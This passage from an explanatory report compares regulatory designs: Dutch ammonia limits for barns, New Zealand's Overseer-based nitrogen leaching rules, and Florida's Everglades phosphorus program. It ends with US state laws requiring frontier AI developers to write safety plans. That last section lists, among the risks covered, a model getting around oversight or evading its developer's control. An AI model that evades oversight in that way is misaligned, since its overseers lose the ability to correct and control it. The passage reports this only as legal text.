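The government plans to keep design standards permanently for fields. Grazing and manure spreading cause about 40 percent of agriculture's ammonia emissions, and the new limit does not cover them. Farmers have few alternatives to the prescribed ways of spreading manure, so a target would give them little extra freedom. The government intends to tighten the prescribed methods instead. It is using a performance standard for barns because farmers have many methods to choose from there.

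The method officials will use to determine a barn's emissions is still undecided. The options include calculating them from farm records, measuring them, or combining the two. Many dairy farmers already use the KringloopWijzer, a program that calculates a farm's nutrient flows and losses from its data. New Zealand has relied more heavily on such calculations.

Wageningen researchers Ros, de Vries and colleagues (2025), who favor farm-level targets, propose a compromise in *Bedrijfsspecifieke doelsturing op verliezen van stikstof en broeikasgassen*. They would check a simple calculation against a few cheap measurements, such as the acidity of the manure, the share of its nitrogen that can readily turn into ammonia, and the urea in the milk, which rises when a cow eats more protein than it can use. Sensors on a limited number of farms would test how well the calculation matched real barns.

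The measurements would also make inspection easier. If officials relied only on calculation, a farmer who claimed credit for low-protein feed and daily manure removal would have to prove both, and someone would have to know how the two interact. Measurements would show part of the result directly. But Ros and colleagues do not think it is feasible to measure emissions from fields, and they would replace existing practice rules only after farm-level targets had been shown to work.

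Their proposal for nitrate resembles MINAS. They recommend a limit on the nitrogen surplus in each farm's soil, supplemented by measurements of the nitrogen left in the soil. Critics they cite, including the government's expert committee on manure law, expect complicated calculations, heavy paperwork and more pressure to commit fraud. The history of MINAS supports the critics on all these points, at least for farms where small errors lead to large penalties. The same danger exists for ammonia. The farm with 4,000 rights complies if it actually emits 640 kilograms, but a 5 percent error could put its calculated emissions at 672, above its limit.

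### Will the limits deliver the cuts?

A limit based on what barns can achieve may still leave national emissions too high. The government wants agriculture to emit 42 to 46 percent less ammonia in 2035 than in 2019. PBL calculated that a 42 percent cut was possible if farmers received support, according to Nieuws.nl's *Van Essen* (2026). The minister called the dairy limit achievable if farmers apply measures and techniques "optimally", according to *Is emissienorm van het kabinet haalbaar of een nieuwe hobbel* (2026) in the Dutch farming magazine Nieuwe Oogst. That is a demanding condition for thousands of separate businesses, and farmers protested against the plan.

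The government therefore plans a second instrument, a national ceiling on ammonia with a ceiling for each livestock sector. If agriculture misses its target and the provinces and interest groups cannot agree on another remedy, the government would, as a last resort, cut production rights, and with them the number of animals, in sectors that exceed their ceilings. The cabinet may be more lenient with farms that have done well against their own limits. Animal numbers are the one quantity that Dutch officials have long been able to control, but the government still has to establish whether the cut would survive in court.

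On 3 November 2026 the minister sent parliament a bill to replace deposition targets with emissions targets. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), the government's announcement, calls the critical deposition value a "moving target" and argues that each sector has more control over its own emissions. A dairy farmer can reduce the ammonia from a barn, but can't control the wind or the traffic that also adds nitrogen to the heath. The bill would set agriculture's target in kilotonnes. Officials would take a first measurement in early 2028 and intervene if the cuts were not on course. Gore-Langton's *Nitrogen law falls short for farmers but may help housebuilding* (2026) reported that industry and transport would have to cut their nitrogen emissions by 50 percent.

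Congress made a similar change in 1972, when it stopped relying mainly on the condition of rivers and began to limit what came out of each pipe. The Dutch change has the same weakness. It limits emissions without accounting for where they occur, and a kilogram of ammonia does more harm beside a bog than far away from one. The government therefore plans stricter rules in zones around vulnerable natural areas. Provinces have until September 2028 to write their own plans for these zones. If a province fails to do so, national rules will apply there, including a limit of 170 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and an average of 1.5 livestock units (a dairy cow is roughly one unit) per hectare across the area.

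The bill alone will not end the permit deadlock, so the government also wants to introduce a minimum threshold on 1 July 2027. Projects with calculated deposition below the threshold would no longer need a permit. This would help housing projects and many farmers whom the 2019 ruling left without valid permission. According to Rijksoverheid, the date depends on final approval of the targets and measures, and on formal rules for the zones and against regional increases in deposition. Builders welcomed the plan, farmers criticized it, and environmentalists were skeptical.

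### Per phosphate right or per hectare

In the autumn of 2026, the sharpest dispute about the dairy limit was over which unit it should use. Suppose two farms each have 4,000 phosphate rights and emit 800 kilograms of ammonia from their barns and manure stores. Farm A has 40 hectares and farm B has 80. To compare them, this example uses an invented limit of 12 kilograms per hectare.

| | Farm A, 40 hectares | Farm B, 80 hectares |
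|---|---|---|
| Emissions now | 800 kg | 800 kg |
| Allowed at 0.164 kg per phosphate right | 656 kg | 656 kg |
| Cut needed | 18% | 18% |
| Allowed at 12 kg per hectare | 480 kg | 960 kg |
| Cut needed | 40% | None |

The cabinet chose phosphate rights so that a farm's ability to comply would not depend on its land or milk yield. The total number of rights is also capped, so emissions from barns cannot grow simply because farmers keep more cows. Farmers can trade the rights, which gives those who struggle to cut emissions another way to comply.

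Harm Holman, a former politician, objects that linking emissions to phosphate rights will make livestock farming more intensive, and wants a limit per hectare instead (Nieuwe Oogst's *‘Koppelen aan fosfaatrechten is zot’* (2026)). In the example, if farm A bought 2,000 more rights, it would be allowed to emit 984 kilograms on the same 40 hectares. Under a limit per hectare, it would have to find more land or cut its emissions per cow. Trade in rights could also move emissions to barns near vulnerable nature without changing the national total. The government has said it must consider whether to prevent rights from moving to unsuitable areas.

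A separate rule would partly address Holman's point. The government plans to limit dairy farms to 2.6 livestock units per hectare by 2035, which would restrict how far farm A could expand. But farm A could also count the land of arable farmers within 25 kilometers if it had an agreement with them, so the rule would not necessarily spread the cows out.

Organic farms and others with few cows per hectare complain instead that they can struggle to meet the limit per right even when they emit little per hectare. Feed additives and manure processing fit badly with their way of farming, and European organic rules forbid some of these measures. An organic farm with enough land near the barn can come close to meeting the ammonia limit by grazing its cows. The government intends to exempt organic farms from the greenhouse gas limit and is considering whether to adjust the ammonia limit for them.

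Neither unit measures the harm to a heath. A limit per right mostly favours farms with clean barns, and a limit per hectare also favours farms with plenty of land. Ros and colleagues describe combining them, with a limit per animal for the barn and an overall limit per hectare for the farm. Farm A would then need both a clean barn and enough land, and officials would have another figure to verify.

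On 17 November the minister declined to rule out a limit per hectare, saying "you should always keep doors open" (Nieuwe Oogst, *Van Essen houdt deurtje open voor emissienorm per hectare*, 2026). Two days later Bromet, an opposition member of parliament, submitted questions asking for a comparison of both units and a version that would let farmers choose between them (*Ammoniaknormen*, 2026). The minister replied by letter on 24 November (reproduced in 1848.nl, *Voor- en nadelen systemen ammoniaknormen*, 2026). Under the June timetable, further scientific checks of the limits are due in early 2027 and draft regulations in the third quarter. The European Commission must also assess the link to phosphate rights under its state aid rules.

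## New Zealand's modelled limits on farm nitrogen

Several regions of New Zealand limit how much nitrogen a farm may leach, meaning how much sinks below the roots of the grass. A computer model called Overseer estimates the leaching from a description of the farm, and councils have compared the estimate with the limit. Nobody measures the leaching itself. The Dutch nutrient balance was also a calculation, but it covered only what crossed the farm gate, where someone could at least weigh and sample the manure.

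The limits grew out of the Resource Management Act 1991, which regulated the effects of activities more than the activities themselves. In principle, a regional council judged a dairy farm by its effect on the river, and a farmer who kept that effect small enough could choose how to farm. The Act applied the reasoning behind performance standards to New Zealand's whole planning system.

A council that wanted to apply this to farms needed a figure for each farm's nitrogen losses. According to the Ministry for the Environment and Ministry for Primary Industries' *Government response to the findings of the Overseer peer review report* (2021), councils began using Overseer around 2005. They relied on it more after 2011, because national freshwater policies led them to seek tighter accounting of farm discharges and no other tool was readily available.

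### From fertilizer advice to legal limits

Overseer dates from the 1980s, when it mainly helped farmers decide how much fertilizer to use. A farmer or adviser enters the farm's livestock, production, crop yields, fertilizer and imported feed, and the software adds data on soil and climate. It then estimates where the nitrogen goes, including how many kilograms per hectare leach from the soil in a year. A slightly wrong estimate may lead a farmer to waste some fertilizer, but it may lead a council to refuse a farm permission to operate.

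Leaching is hard to measure because it varies greatly over short distances. A cow's urine puts far more nitrogen on a small patch of grass than the grass can absorb. A sampler buried under that patch will collect a lot of nitrate, while one a few steps away may collect almost none. Rainfall also changes the result from year to year. According to the Science Advisory Panel's *Overseer whole-model review*, measurements cannot cover the full range of possible conditions.

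### How a software update put farms over the limit

Horizons Regional Council regulates the environment in Manawatū-Whanganui, in the lower North Island. Its main environmental plan, the One Plan, set nitrogen leaching limits for intensive farms in catchments where nitrogen had degraded the water. The limits depend on the land's class, from 1 (most productive) to 8 (least productive). The council's *Plan Change 2 consenting information* (2026) gives the current limits in kilograms of nitrogen per hectare per year. The years run from when the rule takes legal effect.

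| Land class | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 40 | 38 |
| 2 | 41 | 33 | 32 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 23 |
| 4 | 22 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 19 | 13 | 13 |
| 7 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

By year 20, a farm with 60 hectares of class 3 land and 40 of class 6 is allowed to leach 1,900 kilograms of nitrogen, or 19 per hectare. If Overseer estimates 18, the farm complies. If a new version of the software then estimates 27, the farm is 8 kilograms per hectare over its limit, although the farmer has changed nothing and no more nitrogen is reaching the river.

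This happened with the council's original limits, which it calculated with an early version of Overseer. The council expected most farms with good practices to meet them. Later versions gave much higher estimates for some farms, according to Horizons Regional Council's *Plan Change 2* (2026). The farm lobby Federated Farmers (2026) blames a 2015 update for putting 167 dairy farms over the limits "on paper only".

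The council had meant to consider farms above the limits case by case, but its plan also contained policies against exceeding the limits. Rural News Group (2021) reported that court declarations in 2017 left these farms unable to get consent, the permit they needed. Horizons Regional Council's *Proposed Plan Change 2* (2026) puts the number of affected farms at about 250. The council could hardly approve them, and it feared that strict enforcement would seriously damage their businesses. In practice it left them unregulated, which delayed any improvement in water quality.

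Rules for the Lake Taupō area avoided this problem by specifying version 5.4.3 of Overseer, but that version was due to expire in December 2020. Waikato Regional Council's *Waikato Regional Plan Change 2* describes how the council used a faster procedure to amend its rules in time. The council also had to update 83 farming consents and contracts in which farmers traded nitrogen allowances.

Horizons now uses "reference files", which contain the fixed farm data behind each limit. When a new version of Overseer comes out, the council runs the files through it and adjusts the limits to match. If the limit in the example rose by half, from 19 to 28.5, the farm with an estimate of 27 would comply again. In *MWRC One Plan* (2026), the Environment Court accepted this method after a technical review found it workable.

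Reference files keep the limit and the farm's estimate consistent, but they can't show whether either figure matches the nitrogen in the ground. An update may also change the estimate for a farm on unusual soil by more than it changes the reference file.

### The Commissioner and the scientists

In 2018 the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, an independent watchdog, found that neither Overseer as a whole nor many of its component models had ever been independently peer reviewed. The Commissioner also found that much of the information needed to justify using Overseer in regulation was "lacking", and recommended a full review. Outsiders could not easily do one because parts of the software were not public. The Ministry for Primary Industries, the fertilizer industry's association and the research institute AgResearch jointly owned Overseer.

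The government appointed a Science Advisory Panel of local and foreign experts, who met online for about a year from March 2020. They read documents from the owners, including confidential ones, questioned the people who ran the model, and heard from councils that used it. Most of their work was a check of whether the model represented the main ways in which a farm loses nutrients. As the two ministries summarize the results, the panel found several serious faults:

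- Overseer used weather averaged over 30 years and worked in monthly steps. A single storm can wash out a lot of nitrogen, but the model could not represent one.
- It treated the soil as one uniform layer, although water and nutrients vary with depth.
- It concentrated on nitrate sinking through the soil. It left out ammonium and the nitrogen that rain carries over the surface into streams.
- Its nitrogen accounts did not balance. The amount at the start plus the amount added could differ from the amount removed plus the amount left at the end.

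The panel concluded that Overseer could give no "more than a coarse understanding of a farm's nutrient losses".

The panel did not compare Overseer's estimates with field measurements. It argued that such a comparison would be useful only if the model's structure was sound, and would be extremely difficult to make for a model of a whole farm. The review therefore did not establish how accurate the estimates are, and a simplified model can still predict well. The ministries noted that some faults may matter little on flat, well-drained land, where most of the lost nitrogen is nitrate.

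### Can a wrong number still show a real improvement?

Many users of Overseer believed that it did not have to be accurate as long as it showed the direction and size of a change. For example, a farm might leach 40 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare while Overseer estimates 30. If the farmer changes the cows' feed, the true figure might fall to 32 and the estimate to 24. Both figures would have dropped by 20 percent, so a rule requiring a 20 percent cut would work even though both estimates were too low.

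This works only if the change on the farm doesn't also change the error. If the same farmer moved cows from flat land to a hillside, leaching might fall by 8 kilograms while rain washed an extra 8 kilograms off the slope into a stream. A model that left out surface flow would show an improvement even though the stream would be no cleaner.

The panel therefore rejected this defense. It was not confident that Overseer could show whether a change in farming raised or lowered losses across New Zealand's many kinds of farm, let alone by how much. The Commissioner's earlier objection also applies, because using relative estimates in law requires evidence that the errors cancel out, and the Commissioner had found that much of the evidence for using the model in regulation was missing.

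### Checking practices instead of the estimate

In August 2021 the government told councils not to rely on Overseer alone and to use "multiple lines of evidence". It kept supporting the model because existing plans and consents required its use. Horizons Regional Council had been using annual Overseer calculations as the only test of whether some farms met their limits. In a document titled *Overseer*, the council announced that it would be unreasonable to keep requiring these calculations. It would instead check whether farmers had taken the measures promised in their consents and management plans, so it was now enforcing practices even though the farms formally still had a performance standard.

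The ministries worried that some farmers might see a chance to farm more intensively while councils could not rely on the modelled figure. They suggested enforcing the other conditions in consents, such as limits on inputs.

The government had already introduced a national rule of this kind in 2020. Farmers needed a consent to apply more than 190 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen fertilizer per hectare a year. An inspector can check this limit against a farm's fertilizer purchases, but it does not cover imported feed or the urine of extra cows. To get a consent, farmers had to show that no more nitrogen would leach than if they stayed within the limit. Officials had expected applicants to show this with Overseer, so the exception to a simple input limit depended on the same disputed model. After the review, applicants needed other evidence as well.

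The model's owners and the government continued to support Overseer. Horizons Regional Council's *Horizons and Overseer* describes a redevelopment program that reported in August 2023. Modelled and measured nitrate losses correlated strongly in tests, and the Ministry for the Environment revised its guidance to support using the model in regulation.

These tests compared the model's estimates with measurements, which the 2021 review had not done. But a model that estimated exactly half the true loss on every farm would still correlate perfectly with the measurements. A model could also rank farms correctly but misjudge how much one of them would gain from a change in practice. Horizons says it uses Overseer "cautiously" and also considers other evidence.

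### The court's decision and the government's reversal

Horizons proposed new rules, called Plan Change 2, in 2019. After appeals, the Environment Court approved a final version on 10 June 2026. That version kept the nitrogen limits for each land class and gave existing farms that exceeded them a second route to a guaranteed consent.

On that route, a dairy farm had to cut its calculated leaching to 80 percent of its 2012/13 level or to the 75th percentile for its area, whichever was lower. For a farm that had leached 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, 80 percent would be 40, but if the 75th percentile for its area was 36, it would have to reach 36. Farms had to apply for consent within a year of the rules taking effect and make the cut within two years of receiving it.

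A farm that could not do this could still apply, but the council could refuse. The applicant had to reduce leaching "to the maximum extent reasonably practicable in the shortest feasible timeframe". The draft rules also required an assessment of the farm's effects on the values of the local waters, such as their ecological and cultural importance. The court struck out this requirement because it had found that nobody could accurately measure or estimate one farm's effects downstream. The parties who drafted the rules had also worried that each farm's contribution would look too small to matter, much as each factory's had under the American river standards of 1965. Although the law was designed to regulate effects, the test for these farms had become how far the farmer could practicably reduce leaching.

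On 19 August the New Zealand Government announced in *Certainty for Waikato and Manawatū-Whanganui farmers* (2026) that it would remove the fixed reductions. Parliament then changed the rules through the legislation replacing the 1991 Act. The table compares the routes to consent for an existing dairy farm.

| Situation | Court's version, June 2026 | After the government's change |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated leaching is within the land-class limits | Guaranteed consent | Guaranteed consent |
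| Leaching is above the limits, and the farmer applies in the first year | Guaranteed consent if the farm makes the fixed reduction | Guaranteed consent if the farm follows good practices set out in a nutrient management plan |
| The farm does not qualify for either route | Council decides; farmer must cut leaching as far and as fast as practicable | No change |

Federated Farmers had called the fixed reductions "a near impossible ask". Many of the farms had changed hands since 2012, and new owners often lacked the fertilizer, feed and animal records needed to calculate the old leaching rate. This is a good objection to the baseline. A percentage cut is also hardest on farmers who made the cheap improvements before the baseline year. A farmer quoted in the Whanganui Chronicle had made a similar complaint about an earlier Horizons policy, saying that those who had done least would find it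 easiest to improve.

The government removed the required cut altogether instead of changing its size or the baseline, so a farm above the limits could get consent without showing any particular fall in leaching. The ministers said farmers would still have to make "ongoing environmental improvements". The benefit to rivers will depend on which practices the council accepts and whether farmers follow them. On 25 August the council agreed to bring Plan Change 2 into force as soon as practicable.

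The same announcement affected Waikato, where a separate plan had taken 14 years of hearings and appeals. The government said the plan's restrictive parts would not apply during the move to the new law, but existing controls on intensification would remain.

### Limits and practices in the new law

Parliament replaced the 1991 Act in September 2026 with a Planning Act and a Natural Environment Act. The Natural Environment Act keeps ambient standards. Under New Zealand Legislation's *Natural Environment Bill*, as first put to Parliament, the minister would set limits to protect human health and regional councils would set them to protect ecosystems. Officials would have to ignore activities with very small effects unless they contributed to a cumulative effect, as one farm's nitrogen often does.

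The bill originally made caps on resource use the preferred way to enforce these limits. A cap would set the maximum use of a resource possible without breaching a limit, and councils would use it to decide what to allow in rules and permits (DLA Piper, 2026). The farmers' body Beef + Lamb New Zealand objected in *Some improvements but still work to be done on RMA reform legislation*, arguing that regional caps on nitrogen had often been expensive to implement.

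In August the government removed the caps from the bill. The National Party's *A more practical planning system for food and fibre production* (2026) quotes a government official, Simon Court, calling action plans "the primary mechanism" when a limit is at risk. He denied that this materially weakened the limits. According to *Resource management reform* (2026), a summary by the dairy industry body DairyNZ, the final Act also allows limits to be set in words instead of numbers. DairyNZ welcomed the changes.

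A limit on pollution in a river does not specify what any one farmer must do, as American regulators found before 1972. A cap would have been one way to turn the limit into obligations for individual farms, but a nitrogen cap would probably have required a model again. Action plans avoid the need for a model, but they will work only if they lead to specific duties that someone enforces.

New Zealand will rely on freshwater farm plans for much of this work. These plans are a management-based standard in which farmers identify their own risks to water and choose how to reduce them. Under decisions described in the National Party's *Decisions on Freshwater Farm Plans released* (2026), pasture and arable farms of 50 hectares or more generally need a plan. Only higher-risk activities, such as dairy farming and commercial vegetable growing, require outside certification, plus an audit every six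 years. Industry organizations may certify and audit their own members if their plans deliver equivalent results. The government has yet to write the detailed regulations, and farmers will have five years to prepare their plans once the system starts.

Xinhua's *New Zealand passes legislation for new resource management system* (2026) reports that the government intends the new planning system to be running by 2030. Existing regional plans remain in force until the transition ends, and Horizons still asks farmers applying for consent to supply an Overseer estimate.

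## Phosphorus from Florida farmland: required practices checked by measurement

Florida combines a design standard with a performance standard for the farms south of Lake Okeechobee. Each farm must adopt practices that reduce its phosphorus losses. The state then measures the phosphorus leaving the whole area, and the total must be at least 25 percent below a historical baseline.

The farms are in the Everglades Agricultural Area, 280,000 hectares of drained marsh planted mostly with sugarcane. Runoff from the farms flows toward the Everglades, where sawgrass and other native plants had grown with little phosphorus beyond what fell in the rain. By the 1980s, phosphorus from the farms was helping other species invade. Federal permits for discharges from pipes don't cover farm runoff, but the federal government sued the state agency in charge of the canals. The settlement led to Florida's rules.

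The land is so flat that growers have to pump rainwater off their fields into state canals. *Watershed restoration in the Florida Everglades* (Yoder, Roy Chowdhury and Hauck, 2020) reports that the area has 187 small drainage basins, some shared by dozens of farms, and that the pumps also serve as monitoring stations. Florida can therefore measure the phosphorus lost from farmland, while Dutch and New Zealand officials had to calculate nutrient losses.

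### The points list

The rule now in force, the South Florida Water Management District's *Everglades Program* (2018), requires nearly every landowner in the area to have a permit. To get one, a grower must consider each practice on an official list and submit a plan that explains why any omitted practice would not suit the farm. The district assigns points to the practices and normally expects a plan to total at least 25. The table shows the points for an example row-crop plan from the district's *South Florida Environmental Report* (2026).

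| Practice | Points |
|---|---|
| Control where fertilizer lands | 2.5 |
| Prevent fertilizer spills | 2.5 |
| Test the soil before fertilizing | 5 |
| Four sediment controls: clean the canals, level the land, dig sumps, plant filter strips | 5 |
| Hold back the first inch of rain before pumping | 10 |
| Total | 25 |

Holding back rain gives crops time to take up phosphorus and reduces how much water the farm pumps out. A grower who holds back only half an inch earns 5 points and has to earn the other 5 through other practices. Vegetable growers often choose the half-inch option because their crops tolerate flooding less well than sugarcane does.

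Permit holders also measure their own discharge. They record how much water they pump, sample it and send the samples to a certified laboratory. They share some samples with the district so that it can check the results. Inspectors can test the water with an hour's notice or check the practices with a day's notice.

### How the district calculates the cut

To judge the area as a whole, the district takes its own measurements where the canals cross the boundary. Under the law, it compares the result with the load that "would have occurred" in the base period of 1979 to 1988 (quoted in Florida Politics). Wet years wash more phosphorus off the fields, so the district estimates that load with a formula fitted to the base period's rainfall and phosphorus loads. The formula predicts how much phosphorus the old way of farming would have released in the current year's rain.

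For the water year that ended in April 2025, the prediction was about 355 tonnes, and the target was 75 percent of that, or 266 tonnes. The farms released 134 tonnes, 62 percent less than predicted. The target would be lower in a drier year, so farms couldn't meet it just because little rain had fallen. If the formula predicted 200 tonnes, for example, the target would be 150.

The formula is uncertain, so the area fails only if it exceeds the target three years in a row or exceeds a higher limit once. As long as the area passes, the district takes no action against any farm over the amount of phosphorus the farm releases, but it can still penalize a farm that neglects its required practices or monitoring.

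If the area fails, the district sets a maximum load per acre and applies it to the farms that need to reduce theirs. Suppose four farms of equal size lose 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 pounds of phosphorus an acre, and their total of 7.5 has to fall to 5.5. A maximum of 2 pounds would achieve this, and only the fourth farm would have to change. It would have 45 days to submit a better plan and about two years to meet the limit. After that it could face fines or a court order.

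This has never happened, because the area has passed every year since the first test in 1996. South Florida Water Management District's *23rd Annual Public Meeting on the Long-Term Plan* (2026) reports an average phosphorus cut of 57 percent over 30 years. The district calculates that the program has kept 4,986 tonnes of phosphorus out of the canals. South Florida Water Management District (2026) reported a 65 percent cut for the water year that ended in April 2026.

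### Ten parts per billion in the marsh

Florida also has an ambient standard for phosphorus in the Everglades marsh, a long-term average of 10 parts per billion. In the 2025 water year, the farms' runoff averaged 144 parts per billion, even after a 62 percent cut in phosphorus. That concentration would have had to fall by 93 percent to match the marsh standard.

The two standards also measure different things. The farm program limits the weight of phosphorus. Growers can reduce that weight by pumping less water, but the water they still pump may have the same concentration of phosphorus as before. Some phosphorus also comes from Lake Okeechobee and land outside the program.

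The state therefore built five treatment wetlands between the farms and the marsh, covering almost 62,000 acres. Water passes slowly through cattails and underwater plants that take up phosphorus, much of which ends up in the soil. The table gives average phosphorus concentrations for the 2025 water year in parts per billion.

| Treatment wetland | Water entering | Water leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 East | 154 | 25 |
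| 1 West | 187 | 21 |
| 2 | 147 | 39 |
| 3/4 | 127 | 17 |
| 5/6 | 235 | 53 |

Together the wetlands received about 233 tonnes of phosphorus and released 43. They need constant upkeep. After parts of wetland 5/6 dried out, it removed only 45 percent of the phosphorus it received between May and December 2025.

The district has to meet its own limit on the phosphorus leaving each wetland. The yearly average may never exceed 19 parts per billion, and it may exceed 13 in no more than three years out of five. Only wetland 3/4 was below 19 in the 2025 water year, though three of the five were the year before. Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says* reported that the district blamed heavy rain in June 2024 and that no wetland fully met the two-part limit.

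Florida Bulldog (2026) reported that the deadlines for meeting the limit had arrived by August 2026. The state has finished every construction project in its cleanup program. In *Failure to meet court-ordered phosphorus pollution limits for the Everglades* (2026), a letter to state officials, the advocacy group Friends of the Everglades argued that roughly 100,000 more acres are needed to store and treat water.

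In the 2025 water year, about 97 percent of the marsh's interior was clean enough, with phosphorus below 10 parts per billion. The areas damaged by earlier pollution still failed at least one part of the state's four-part test, which covers single years and single monitoring stations as well as the five-year average. Phosphorus stays in soil and plants and can return to the water years later, so these areas may recover slowly even if the inflow becomes much cleaner.

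### Why regulators rarely limit each farm's runoff

Few farming regions have pumps where officials can sample the water. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service concluded that limits on runoff were not feasible for diffuse pollution with the monitoring technology of the time, and it knew of no such limits in use.

Runoff is hard to see, and it also depends on the weather. A farm might exceed its limit in one wet month despite good management, so a fair rule would have to apply to an average or to how often the farm exceeds a certain level. Officials would need many measurements to establish either. Because of phosphorus stored in the soil, it could take years longer for those measurements to show whether a farm is well managed.

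In 1986 the economists James Shortle and James Dunn argued that regulating farmers' practices is more efficient than regulating their runoff, given uncertainty about weather and costs. An invented example shows one reason. One farming method loses 10 kilograms of phosphorus every year, while another loses nothing for nine years and 100 kilograms in the tenth, when a storm hits. Both average 10 kilograms a year, so a limit on average runoff would allow both or neither.

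But suppose the harm to a lake equals the square of the kilograms of phosphorus lost, so that doubling the phosphorus quadruples the harm. The first method then does 100 units of harm a year and the second an average of 1,000. A regulator who knows this can discourage the second method directly. Shortle and Dunn preferred using charges or payments tied to practices, because farmers know their own costs better than officials do.

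A rule about farming practices can still fail to protect the environment, because the same amount of fertilizer may pollute more on one field than on another. Farmers may also replace a restricted practice with another harmful one, for example by using less herbicide but plowing more, which causes erosion. Florida's shared measurement can show whether the practices are working overall, but not which ones work.

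*Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation* (Hueth and Melkonyan, 2003) gives another reason to combine rules. In the paper's model, a firm can't pay a penalty larger than its wealth. The largest penalty it can pay may be enough to make it choose good equipment but not enough to make it run the equipment carefully. If inspections are cheap, the regulator can inspect the day-to-day work.

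### Charging every farm for the total

In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a way to control pollution by measuring shared water, without finding out who polluted it. Suppose ten farms drain into a canal. Each kilogram of phosphorus above a target does $50 of damage, and each farm can prevent a kilogram for $30. If the farms split the cost of the damage equally, a farm that prevents a kilogram saves only $5, so it does nothing.

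Under Segerson's charge, every farm pays the full $50 for each kilogram above the target. Preventing a kilogram now costs a farm $30 and saves it $50. Nobody pays if the canal meets the target, and every farm receives $50 for each kilogram below it. But if one farm puts the canal 20 kilograms over the target, all ten farms owe $1,000 each, including the nine that did nothing wrong. The state then collects $10,000 for $1,000 of damage.

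The charge works only if farmers can predict how their own decisions will affect the phosphorus measured in the canal. The USDA Economic Research Service doubted that they could, since they would also have to know what their neighbors were doing.

Florida's rule judges polluters by their combined total, as Segerson proposed, but doesn't charge them for each kilogram. If they fail as a group, individual farms face limits instead. The 1994 law that set up the program also gave growers credits against a tax on their land when the whole area cut its phosphorus by more than 25 percent, which gave them a shared reason to exceed the minimum.

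### Free riders, careful farms and paper plans

A farm in a collective program can do little to reduce its own phosphorus and rely on its neighbors' reductions. Yoder and colleagues looked for this behavior in data from 166 of the drainage basins between 1994 and 2016. In the wet season, phosphorus losses per hectare fell in 80 basins, rose in 23 and had no clear trend in 63. The increases were mostly small, but pumping relative to rainfall rose in 40 basins.

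These results are consistent with some free riding but don't prove it. A basin without a trend may have made a large cut early and maintained it. A basin with rising losses may have switched from sugarcane to vegetables, but the researchers had no crop records for individual basins. The area as a whole still passed easily. Yoder and colleagues credit peer pressure among growers, which was probably easier to apply because three sugar organizations manage most of the land. Sugarcane also helps because it absorbs phosphorus and tolerates wet soil. Thousands of unrelated farms growing other crops might do worse.

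The collective target now puts little pressure on growers. In the 2025 water year, the farms could have released almost twice as much phosphorus and still met it. While the total stays so low, a grower whose phosphorus losses are rising faces little risk of consequences under the rule, and further cuts earn a grower no credit in the compliance test. Yoder and colleagues recommend more incentives for continued improvement.

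Florida has mostly avoided punishing careful farms for their neighbors' pollution. Even if the area failed, the limit per acre would affect the farms with the highest phosphorus losses. In 1992, growers could also sign up to have their own baseline measured. Those who cut their load by 25 percent from that baseline, after adjusting for weather, face no further demands over their load as long as they maintain the cut. But since the area has never failed, nobody knows how well these protections would work in a dispute.

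The measurements at the boundary are good evidence that the practices as a group reduce the phosphorus leaving the farmland. The exact percentage is less certain because it compares a measured load with a modelled one. If the model overestimates what the old farming practices would have released, the program's cuts are smaller than reported. Melodie Naja, then chief scientist of the Everglades Foundation, told WLRN (2016) that the 68 percent cut in the first compliance year was surprisingly large, since such practices usually take several years to affect water quality. Some growers had started before the deadline, which may explain part of the cut.

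There is less evidence that the points reflect how well each practice works. Holding back an inch of rain earns twice as many points as holding back half an inch, yet Yoder and colleagues found no significant difference in phosphorus trends between basins using the two practices. They caution that monthly data may be too coarse to detect a difference. Since October 2020, researchers have been studying six farms to find out why farms with similar practices lose different amounts of phosphorus.

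## Laws that require AI developers to write and follow a safety plan

The first laws on frontier AI models mostly require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it, which makes them management-based standards. They rarely prescribe a safety method or a result, because nobody can measure how close a model has come to helping someone build a biological weapon in the way that Florida's officials can test whether farming practices work by measuring the water that leaves the farms.

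California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to write and follow a safety plan, using a common template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 315's main duties start a year later. SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Lawmakers estimated that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

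President Trump opposes state AI laws, and in December 2025 he issued an order that could lead agencies to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. Colorado, Utah and Texas rolled back or narrowed legislation, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that the order did not stop the three frontier laws. The European Union's AI Act is older and broader than these state laws, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

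### What a developer must write

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only a "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, has to write a safety framework. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics. The developer must describe how it:

- sets capability thresholds, tests models against them and adds safeguards according to the results;
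- reviews those tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to serious incidents;
- manages risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight;
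- draws on recognized standards, updates the framework and makes sure its staff carry it out.

The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

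The law lets each developer decide what its plan contains. Suppose two companies test whether their models can help a biology student make a dangerous virus. In its plan, Company A commits to withholding any model that gets the student through at least half of the steps. Company B commits to withholding only a model that gets the student through all of them. If each company then releases a model that gets the student through 60 percent of the steps, only Company A has broken the law, although the two models are equally dangerous.

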